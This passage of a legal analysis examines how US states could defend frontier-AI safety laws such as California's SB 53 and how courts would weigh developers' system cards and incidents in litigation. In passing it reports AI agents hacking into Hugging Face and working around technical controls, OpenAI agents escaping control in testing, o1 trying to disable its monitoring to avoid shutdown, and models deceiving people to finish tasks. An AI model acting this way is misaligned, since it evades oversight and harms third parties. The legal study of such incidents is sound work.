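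SB 976 also required companies to publish how many minors used their services and how many had a parent's consent. In December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) blocked that requirement because Judge Davila saw no reason why publishing the numbers would reduce the harm. California did not appeal. This part of the case should worry anyone defending a disclosure law, because proof that the danger was real would not have saved the requirement.

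### Would a state get the deference that Congress gets?

A state legislature probably cannot claim the national security deference that Congress received in *Humanitarian Law Project*, because the majority's reasons were specific to the federal government. The majority wrote that Congress and the president are "uniquely positioned" to judge what will help terrorists and damage foreign policy. It also noted that most federal judges do not start the day with briefings on new threats to the country, which is also true of most state legislators.

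Claiming this deference could backfire. The Constitution gives foreign affairs to the federal government, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A state that defended SB 53 as protection against Chinese hackers would invite the argument that the threat is a federal matter.

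The federal executive also supported the law in *Humanitarian Law Project*, but it might oppose a state's AI law. A challenger could cite President Trump's dismissal of AI fears, and the state could respond by citing the federal order requiring AI companies to report security incidents.

*Turner* deference is a better prospect. Courts give it partly because legislators are better than judges at gathering and weighing large amounts of information. This is also true of state legislators, though they often do it less thoroughly than Congress. The other reason is the respect that federal courts owe Congress as an equal branch of government, which does not apply to a state. When California asked for this deference in *Brown*, Scalia refused because strict scrutiny applied, but he did not say that states can never have it.

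States and cities have also won with limited evidence in cases that did not involve national security. In *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), a case about adult businesses, four justices said that a city may have no data on whether a new solution works, because nobody has tried it. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld a Florida rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. It accepted that a state cannot easily document damage to public confidence in judges. A challenger would answer that everyone in that case agreed the interest was genuine, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

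Under intermediate scrutiny, a state could reasonably expect a court to give some weight to its predictions, but not to fill gaps in the evidence as generously as the Supreme Court did for Congress.

### If the state says it wants to stop AI break-ins

A state that says its law aims to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computer systems can cite the July attack on Hugging Face, which is already well proven. It would have to infer only that such an attack could happen again, not predict a new kind of harm.

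The state's best argument would combine the quality of its proof with how common the problem is among the companies the law covers. Florida had no such proof in *Edenfield*, and the government in *Playboy* could not say how many homes were affected. SB 53's main duties apply to only a few developers, and models from at least four of the leading ones have broken into outside systems. The agents' motives would hardly matter, because Hugging Face lost credentials and code regardless.

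The challenger's best reply would be that SB 53 is aimed at far larger losses than break-ins of this kind cause. The act might not have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face. In *Edenfield*, the Supreme Court said it would not replace the interest a state puts forward with another one, so if the state named the wrong harm, a judge would not substitute the right one. A law that leaves out most examples of a harm also raises doubts about whether the state is really trying to prevent that harm.

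The state could answer that a government does not have to deal with every part of a problem at once, as the Court repeated in the TikTok case. That answer is good when a law covers the worst part of the problem, but weaker when the law misses nearly all the examples the state relies on.

A challenger would also say that hacking is already a crime. But the main federal computer-crime law mostly punishes people who access a system intentionally, and OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to attack anyone. A state could fairly argue that existing law leaves a gap.

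Other legislatures could avoid the mismatch by writing laws that cover ordinary break-ins. Such laws would rest on proven harm, but critics could more easily attack them as too heavy a response to modest damage, and harm from break-ins could not justify duties about biological weapons.

### If the state says it wants to prevent mass casualties

Preventing mass deaths is as strong an interest as a state can have, and the legislature expressed concern in SB 53's findings about catastrophes from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, so incidents and capability findings can only support a prediction of one.

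The state would rely mainly on the TikTok case. In that case, the government showed that TikTok held the data, that China could demand it and that China had done similar things before, but not that the harm had happened. The state could show that models have the dangerous skills, that people and agents have opportunities to use them, and that agents have already caused smaller harms of a related kind. It would argue that its prediction is therefore a "reasonable inference" from substantial evidence, which is what the Court required of Congress. Like Congress, it would not have to put a probability on the outcome.

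The prediction is strongest for a large cyberattack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out the steps such an attack would require without human direction, though on a much smaller scale. Malicious software released by human attackers has already done damage on the larger scale. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost companies around the world about $10 billion, by a former White House adviser's estimate. Some of that was lost business, and SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, so a challenger could dispute how much would qualify.

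As evidence that a biological attack is a real risk, the state can cite Anthropic's finding about known weapons, but it has no smaller incident to cite. The challenger would cite the 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

A challenger would first argue that an AI catastrophe is more steps away than the harm predicted in the TikTok case. That harm required only one more event, China asking for the data, while a catastrophe requires several, and nobody has measured how likely they are. The challenger would then quote *Playboy*, where the government lost partly because it could not say how likely a child was to see anything, and point out that the TikTok ruling covers one company tied to a foreign adversary. Under strict scrutiny, the challenger would also quote Scalia's line about uncertainty, which is a serious obstacle because uncertainty is the main feature of this evidence.

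The agents' motives would also matter much more than motives do in ordinary break-ins, because a break-in done only to pass a test is weaker evidence that agents will defy human control.

The state's best response is that SB 53 is much less burdensome than the laws in these cases. The TikTok act threatened to close a platform with 170 million American users, and California's video game law banned sales to minors. SB 53 requires a few very large companies to publish documents and report accidents. Courts do not formally require less proof of harm when a law is mild, but under intermediate scrutiny they weigh the burden on speech against the state's interest. A modest burden should therefore make a judge more willing to accept a reasonable prediction of harm.

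On present evidence, a court applying intermediate scrutiny would probably accept a prediction of a catastrophic cyberattack as proof that the danger is real, and there is a fair chance it would accept a prediction of a biological attack. A court applying strict scrutiny could easily reject either, as *Brown* shows.

### Can a state name both?

Governments often give more than one reason for a law. In the TikTok case, the government also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. That argument was riskier because it came close to regulating the content of speech. The justices did not rule on it and upheld the act only on the data-collection argument, concluding that Congress would have passed the act for that reason alone. They noted that the House of Representatives' report was mostly about data collection, that no legislator seemed to dispute that risk, and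 that the act had passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

A state could try the same approach, offering break-ins as a proven harm and catastrophe as a predicted one. For SB 53, it would be hard to show that California would have passed the act just to stop break-ins. The act's definitions leave out most break-ins, and it became law in 2025, before the 2026 attacks.

The state could more convincingly name one interest, preventing catastrophic harm, and offer the break-ins as evidence for it. It would give up the advantage of a harm that has already happened, but it would be defending the law the legislature actually passed, and a judge would have no reason to suspect that its lawyers had invented the purpose after the attacks.

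## What weight would a court give a company's assessment of its own models?

A state that defends SB 53 by pointing to the 2026 break-ins will also want to cite what developers have written about their own models, such as Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. How much weight a court gives that conclusion depends mainly on what the state uses it to prove.

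A legislature may rely on newspaper stories, letters and reports that would be inadmissible at trial. A court reviewing the law also applies looser evidence rules to general facts about the world than to facts about the parties. A state can therefore usually cite a system card to support a general prediction about AI, even if the company that wrote it is not in court. The rules are stricter when someone uses the card to prove that a particular company did something wrong, as several plaintiffs suing AI developers may try to do.

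### General facts and facts about the parties

A legislative fact is a general fact about the world that bears on whether a law is valid, such as whether frontier models can help a novice make a weapon. An adjudicative fact is a fact about a party to the case, such as whether OpenAI's staff mishandled the alert of 27 June.

The rules of evidence mainly govern adjudicative facts. Judges can learn legislative facts from published studies, outsiders' briefs and their own reading. In 1908, Louis Brandeis successfully defended Oregon's limit on women's working hours with a brief that contained over 100 pages of reports on long hours and very little legal argument. But when Justice Breyer attached to his dissent in *Brown* lists of studies on violent video games, which he had compiled with help from the Supreme Court's library, Justice Scalia objected that most of them were outside the record.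 A state would therefore be wise to put the system cards it relies on into the record.

A state does not need evidence about its own territory or about the company suing it. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a suburb of Seattle restrict adult cinemas based on Seattle's experience, because a city may use evidence "reasonably believed to be relevant" to its problem. In its second *Turner* decision (1997), the Court asked whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, not whether Congress was right.

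In *Alameda Books*, four justices described how a dispute over such evidence should proceed. The city must first offer evidence that fairly supports its reason for the law. The challenger can then cast doubt on that evidence or produce contrary evidence. If the challenger succeeds, the city must produce more evidence. A court need not follow these steps in a case about AI, but they suggest how it might treat a system card. The card would probably be enough to meet the state's initial burden, and the result would then depend on how well the company could rebut it.

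### The rules that matter at a hearing

A challenge to SB 53 would probably go to a federal court, where the Federal Rules of Evidence apply. Those rules generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its contents are true. A system card is hearsay if a state offers it to prove what a model can do, but not if the state offers it only to show what legislators had read.

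**Opposing-party statements.** Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party use its opponent's statements despite the hearsay rule. The company need not have thought it was making an admission, and the state does not have to show that the statement was reliable. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra meets its Critical threshold could therefore be evidence against OpenAI without an expert to defend the tests behind it. OpenAI could still dispute the conclusion, and a judge could believe its later explanation.

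The rule only allows a company's statement to be used against that company. Anthropic could not use it to introduce its own card as proof that the risk from its models is low. It would normally have to call a witness, whom the state could cross-examine. If the state quotes the card selectively, Rule 106 lets the company insist that the judge also consider any other part that fairness requires.

Rule 803(8), the public records exception, admits a public office's factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview might qualify, if the court accepts that a foreign body's test is an investigation of this kind. The rule does not cover findings by METR and Redwood, which are private groups, so a state would probably have to call their researchers as witnesses to prove what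 happened at Hugging Face. An attorney general's complaint does not qualify either, because it contains allegations, not findings.

**Expert testimony.** Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether others can test the method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether specialists accept it. An expert could safely testify that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges. The expert would find it much harder to defend a claim that a score on a written virology test shows how much a model would help a terrorist, because nobody has measured that relationship. Experts may also rely on an inadmissible system card if specialists in the field reasonably rely on such documents.

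**Later safety measures.** Rule 407 stops a plaintiff from using improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised stronger controls and "more isolated" test environments after the Hugging Face attack. A plaintiff in federal court could not use those changes to prove negligence, but if OpenAI denied that better isolation was possible, the plaintiff could use them to show that it was. Many courts hold that the rule does not cover a company's investigation of an accident, so OpenAI's technical report would probably be admissible.

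Rule 407 should rarely matter when a state defends a statute, because the state is not trying to prove anyone was at fault. The rule also does not cover a precautionary designation that a developer makes before any harm occurs.

Rule 201 lets a judge take judicial notice of an adjudicative fact, which means accepting it without proof, if nobody could reasonably dispute it. A judge could take notice that OpenAI published a system card on a certain date with certain words in it, but not that the card's conclusions about Astra are correct, since experts can reasonably dispute them.

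Courts relax most of these rules when a company asks for a preliminary injunction, as xAI did in its case against California. The Supreme Court explained in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that judges usually decide such requests with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. The federal appeals courts for California, New York and Illinois let judges consider hearsay at this stage. The first ruling on an AI safety law would therefore probably depend more on how convincing a system card is than on whether it is admissible.

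The table shows how a state could use different kinds of evidence if the case went to trial and the judge applied the rules strictly.

| Evidence | How a state could use it | What the challenger would attack |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger's own system card | As an opposing-party statement | What the finding means, and whether it was precautionary |
| A rival's system card | Through a witness from the rival, or an expert who relies on it | Whether the rival's models resemble the challenger's |
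| The UK's network test | Perhaps as a public record | The lack of active defenders |
| METR and Redwood's investigation | Through the researchers' testimony | The limits OpenAI set on their access |
| The total in an incident database | Through an expert who can explain how editors collect entries | Duplicates and unproven allegations |

### A developer that sues despite its own system card

If OpenAI challenged SB 53, California would quote the finding about Astra and OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attack was a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times prints the rest of that statement, in which OpenAI calls the attack evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents "are now able to work around technical controls". This is harder to dismiss than a warning about the future because OpenAI is describing something that has already happened.

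OpenAI could reply that some of its designations were precautionary. That is a good answer if a state cites OpenAI's biology designation as proof that Astra can help a novice make a weapon. It is much weaker if the state only has to show that its concern was reasonable. OpenAI installed expensive safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, so it would struggle to explain why a legislature was unreasonable to worry about the same thing. The reply also fails for hacking, because OpenAI's designation of Astra in that area changed from a precaution to a finding in September.

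The company might also object that its tests were simulated. This is a serious objection for biology, where the evidence is mostly written questions. For hacking, OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack copies of real software, and the simulation is not a problem if the copies match the software people use. The objection is stronger against the UK's network test.

OpenAI could add that it had turned off the public safeguards. The state could then ask for evidence that those safeguards work, and at trial the company could not simply submit its own system card as proof.

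A developer in this position would probably do better to concede that the danger is real. A company can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still object to a state telling it what to publish. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri has said that governments "have an important role to play in setting robust safety standards", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), but that doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular state's law. The dispute would then be about whether publishing a safety framework makes anyone safer, which is where the state's evidence is weakest.

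### A developer facing a rival's system card

The company most likely to challenge a safety law in court may have published little of the evidence the state would use to defend it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that xAI challenged California's training-data law, while OpenAI and Anthropic posted the required disclosures and did not sue. If xAI also challenged SB 53, California would probably depend heavily on what xAI's competitors have published.

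A rival's card is not xAI's statement, so Rule 801(d)(2) does not apply. California could still use the card as evidence of a legislative fact, as Renton used Seattle's studies. A law's validity usually depends on the general problem it addresses, not on one company's contribution to it. That would weaken xAI's objection that the card describes somebody else's models, and it means a company could not escape SB 53 just by proving that its own models are safe. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to commercial speech in *United States v. Edge Broadcasting* (1993), where it upheld a ban on lottery advertising by a North Carolina radio station even though most of the station's listeners lived in Virginia, where the lottery was legal.

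xAI could also say that its rivals exaggerate the danger to sell their products or to win favourable rules. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly make this argument about their own cards, but it is open to a competitor. California could avoid much of the problem by relying on the Hugging Face attack and the UK's tests, which don't depend on trusting a competitor's account.

xAI would also face questions about its own files. A company that sues has to answer the other side's relevant requests for documents, and California could ask for its unpublished safety tests. If those tests showed dangerous capabilities, the state would have an opposing-party statement after all. If xAI had not run any, its lawyers would find it harder to claim that its models are safe. The state would get little of this before a ruling on a preliminary injunction, which often comes within months.

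California might try to use Elon Musk's 2023 statement to Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction" (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A court would have to decide whether he was speaking for xAI, which he founded that year, or only for himself. Either way, the statement is an opinion about the future and does not describe what xAI's models can do.

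### A trade association whose members wrote the cards

Trade associations bring many challenges to technology laws. Because an association is legally separate from its members, a system card that OpenAI wrote is not automatically the association's statement. A state could argue that the association had adopted the card or that the members are the real parties, but it would be simpler to use the card as evidence of a legislative fact or to subpoena the members.

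An association can sue for its members only if the case does not need their individual participation. This was a problem in the litigation over social media feeds, where the Ninth Circuit wanted facts about how each company's software works. It would be less of a problem in a challenge to SB 53, because every large developer has to publish the same kinds of documents. But if an association argued that its members' models are harmless, it would raise questions that only the members could answer.

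An association would probably ask the court to strike down the whole law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a challenger who does this under the First Amendment must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. SB 53's main duties apply to only a few companies, so if Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings justify applying the law to those two, a large share of its applications would be constitutional.

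The association could reply that its members disagree about AI risk and that it speaks for all of them. The industry does disagree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has objected to the idea that AI is too dangerous to distribute widely. But a judge may be reluctant to call a danger speculative at the request of an association whose most prominent members have published evidence of it.

### What the tobacco cases show

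The best-known American case about an industry's own documents is *United States v. Philip Morris*. The federal government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law, alleging they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. The trial included almost 14,000 exhibits. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in 2006, and an appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

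Kessler compared what the companies had said in private with what they had told the public. In 1963, for example, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug", but in 1994 the heads of the largest tobacco companies denied under oath that nicotine was addictive. The documents proved that the companies knew their public statements were false, as a fraud case requires.

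The government did not need the tobacco companies' internal documents to prove that smoking kills people, because decades of medical research had already shown it. Judge Kessler put the toll at about 440,000 American deaths a year. AI has nothing comparable, since no one has counted deaths from the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 addresses. A state would be using developers' documents to help establish the danger itself, and a company's belief in a danger is much weaker evidence of how large that danger is than epidemiology is.

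The tobacco documents were also secret. A company has little reason to exaggerate its product's harm in a private memo, whereas a public system card may be partly an advertisement. The memos also proved deception because they contradicted public statements. A published card cannot by itself show that a company hid the danger it describes. Internal AI documents could resemble the tobacco files if they showed that a company privately doubted the safeguards it praised in public, but such evidence would support a fraud claim more directly than a safety law.

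*Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001) is closer to a challenge to SB 53, because it concerned rules that burdened speech. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. Federal law overrode the rules for cigarettes, so the Supreme Court applied the *Central Hudson* test only to smokeless tobacco and cigars. The Court accepted that Massachusetts had shown a real problem that the advertising rules would help solve. The evidence came largely from federal agencies and published research, including a finding that smokeless tobacco companies had raised sales tenfold by targeting young men.

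Cigar makers had objected that the evidence was mostly about other products. The Court answered with evidence about cigars, including a government study of rising use among minors. A state that uses Anthropic's findings to defend its law against a challenge by xAI could face the same objection, and a judge may want some evidence about xAI's type of product. The state could answer that two frontier chatbots have far more in common than cigars and chewing tobacco do.

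Massachusetts had strong proof of harm but still lost on two rules because they were badly designed. The 1,000-foot rule would have banned nearly all outdoor tobacco advertising in some cities. The other rule kept indoor advertisements at least five feet above the floor, which the Court did not think would do much good because children can look up.

### The lawsuits that quote companies' warnings

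Several plaintiffs have sued AI developers and used the companies' statements against them. They mostly rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid deceptive or unfair business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or property. The cases do not challenge any statute.

| Plaintiff and date | Main claims | Order sought on AI development | Status in November 2026 |
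|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards and approval | Motion of 28 September pending |
| Eight states, 14 October 2026 | Deceptive practices, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI shows that they are aligned with human values | No reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November 2026 | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | No system more capable than each company's current best | No reported ruling |
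| California, 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models | No reported ruling |

No court appears to have published a ruling that admits, excludes or weighs a system card.

#### The nonprofits' case against five developers

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. They object to five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

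- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the plaintiff groups' allegation that "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The groups also cite executives' warnings, OpenAI's "warning shot" statement and Anthropic's filing for investors.

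Some of these statements would be more useful than others. Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed, so it cannot be OpenAI's statement. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly could count against Anthropic, but not automatically against Google or Meta. If *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) summarises the complaint accurately, the plaintiffs also overstate Anthropic's warning about insurance, because they leave out the possibility that insurers simply lack the expertise.

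California's rules of evidence could also make a difference. Federal courts admit what employees say about matters within their jobs as evidence against their employer, but California courts generally do so only if the company authorised the employee to speak for it. Evan Hubinger's comment that AI could kill everyone would therefore probably be admissible against Anthropic in federal court, but in a California state court Anthropic could object that he was speaking for himself.

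The groups also have to show that the companies injured them. A private plaintiff can sue under California's unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. Swenson reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in the state medical association's suit against the insurer Aetna, but the groups will have to prove their costs. The defendants can argue that the loss came from the groups' own choices.

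#### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users. In September, it asked the court in Highlands County for temporary orders lasting until the case ends. Besides limiting new models, the orders would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting the product's safety and accuracy. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state cites AI systems that hacked other companies' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge.

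Florida relies unusually heavily on what OpenAI's leaders have said. Its lawyers argue that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" the injunction. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* traces this claim partly to Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. That stretches his words, because someone can support a slowdown that binds every developer and still oppose an order that binds only his own company while competitors continue. OpenAI made a similar point when it said that rules should apply to the whole industry.

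In another doubtful paraphrase, Florida's lawyers wrote in the motion that the defendants "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works". WLRN explains that this refers to comments by Altman and others that AI is advancing so fast that countries need to cooperate on safety. Those comments don't rule out that the defendants lack a full understanding of AI, but they don't admit it either.

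Some of the other evidence is also open to challenge. The motion quotes the resignation message of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI but was leaving Anthropic when he wrote it, so OpenAI could object that a former employee does not speak for it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*, the state also cited reports of tens of thousands of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. A judge would want to know who counted the incidents and how they defined them.

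Because Altman is a defendant, a court in Florida could treat his 2015 remark as evidence against him personally, but not as a statement by OpenAI. The remark would still not show that ChatGPT deceived anyone or made anyone less safe.

The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. On the Friday before Florida filed, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models. The company can argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary, and Florida can answer that OpenAI can end the pause at any time.

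#### The eight states' suits

Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem compassionate and to agree with people too readily, and that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI responded that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

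These suits are mostly about harm that has allegedly happened to individual users. A state could prove much of its case with conversation logs, medical records and OpenAI's advertising, without relying on the company's dangerous-capability findings. But the demand about self-improving models concerns a future danger. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* also reports that Nebraska relies on a law about designing online products for children, and that West Virginia sued eight OpenAI companies. Different courts could therefore reach different results on similar evidence.

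### Why these plaintiffs have to prove more

A state defending SB 53 needs to show that legislators made a reasonable prediction about an industry. It does not have to prove that any company broke a rule, and a mistake about one company's models need not defeat the law. A plaintiff suing a developer normally has to prove that that company did what the plaintiff alleges and that this was more likely than not unlawful. To get a permanent order against future conduct, the plaintiff also has to show a real threat of future harm.

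A system card could help show that the company knew of the danger, which is one part of such a case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was hazardous. A developer that publishes a finding about dangerous hacking skills can hardly claim later that it did not know about them. But the lead paint was already in homes when California's counties and cities sued, whereas the nonprofits want an order against systems that do not exist yet. An estimated 10% or 25% chance of disaster also falls well short of proof that disaster is more likely than not.

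That comparison is a little unfair to the plaintiffs, because a court does not always have to find a disaster more likely than not before it acts. It can weigh a smaller chance of very serious harm against the burden of an order. But an order freezing development at five companies would be an extremely heavy burden, so a judge would want strong evidence. Temporary orders require less proof than a final judgment. Florida courts also generally presume irreparable harm when the government sues to protect public safety, which should make the state's motion easier to win than a private group's.

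The orders the plaintiffs want are also much broader than SB 53's duties to publish and report. An order that stopped companies from training better models would need its own justification, and the companies might argue that it restricts their speech. Evidence strong enough to support a disclosure law could easily be too weak to support such an order.

### How California's complaint could affect its defence of SB 53

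California's suit against OpenAI is the best example so far of a government using a developer's private admission. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure of 80 incidents comes from this alleged admission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

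OpenAI's admission could be stronger evidence than a system card, because OpenAI made it to an investigator and wasn't trying to impress customers. But so far the state has only alleged that OpenAI made it. "Lost control" may be the state's own phrase, and a court would need OpenAI's actual statement to know whether the 80 cases include trivial ones. If OpenAI has withheld the details, as the state alleges, California may not be able to tell yet.

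California calls OpenAI's public statements about the attack "self-serving" while relying on its admission about the 80 cases. Under the rules of evidence, a party may use its opponent's damaging statements and dispute the flattering ones. A judge would still want a reason to believe the admission but not the public statements. The state could reasonably argue that a company is more likely to be truthful when a statement damages its own interests.

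A challenger to SB 53 could use the complaint to argue that California itself blames ordinary corporate carelessness, not uncontrollable AI. In it, the attorney general's office, which would normally defend the law, wrote that OpenAI's statements had "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. The office attributed the attack to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

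The quotation would be unfair without the rest of the complaint. The state also alleges that the models behave unpredictably and often deceive people to finish their tasks, and it quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Careless testing and a dangerous model can both contribute to the same accident. California could also argue that carelessness is a good reason for SB 53, since requiring companies to publish and follow their safety procedures would do little good if they were already careful.

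## Which safety rules does this evidence support, and can it include later events?

AI incidents and developers' findings most strongly support a duty to report incidents, and least support a general ban on training or releasing advanced models. All three state safety laws predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A state defending its law can probably still cite the attack as further proof of a danger the legislature already had in mind, but a court will probably disregard it if the state offers it as a new reason for the law.

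### What lawmakers cited

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly over evidence. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he accepted that California might need its own rules but insisted that they "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

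A company could quote that objection against SB 53, which also selects models by computing power. The legislature seems to have expected the objection. In one of SB 53's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. The report takes no position on any bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*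 (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. SB 53's findings also cite the report and hearing testimony as reflecting the advances in AI that could pose a catastrophic risk.

Much of the report's evidence of danger came from developers:

- OpenAI warned in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.
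- Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" in February 2025 that its next model would need stronger weapons safeguards, and added them in May.
- In one test, OpenAI's o1 was led to believe that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

This record has two weaknesses in court. First, it consists mostly of warnings about what the next model might do, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that the tests of deceptive behaviour probably did not show an immediate risk. Second, the evidence is growing but still unclear on the dangers that SB 53's findings name, which are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. That classification, which Bommasani and colleagues use, comes from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report treats scams, sexual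 deepfakes and privacy violations as established harms.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore turned to the history of other industries. Cigarette makers and oil companies told the public that the science was uncertain while their own research pointed to serious harm from their products. The internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users and never fixed some of its early security flaws. In 1988, Cornell student Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the computers on the network, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of the network's computers within a day.

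The histories of tobacco and oil are good evidence that companies can know more about a danger than the public does, which is a reason to require disclosure. They provide little evidence about how dangerous AI is, and the report does not claim that AI companies have the same motives. The Morris worm is closer to the 2026 break-ins, because its author also lost control of a program he did not intend to cause damage. The report is less convincing when it compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose harm people can predict without seeing one explode. Physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, but no one can yet make that calculation for an AI catastrophe.

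SB 53's findings also explain why California did not leave disclosure to the companies. According to the findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The California Report offers some support for this by citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave 14 developers an average score of 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing how they reduce them. The scores are now two years old, and the report's lead writer, Rishi Bommasani, also led the index, so a state defending the law should probably commission a new assessment.

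New York and Illinois left thinner records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the act to match California's SB 53. Several of its findings copy SB 53 almost word for word, but the one on catastrophic risk leaves out California's list of dangers, according to the New York State Senate's text.

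Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version of SB 315 before final passage, contains no legislative findings. A sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said the purpose was to have safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure*). A state can defend a law without formal findings. Justice Kennedy wrote in the first *Turner* case that Congress need not compile the kind of record an agency must. But without findings, the state's lawyers have to work out the law's purpose from its definitions and the sponsors' remarks.

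| Law | When the governor signed it | Danger the lawmakers named | Evidence that had become public since the previous law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Hacking, biological attacks and loss of control | Developers' warnings and precautionary designations |
| RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended version on 27 March 2026 | "Catastrophic risks" | Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign; the laboratory trial with novices |
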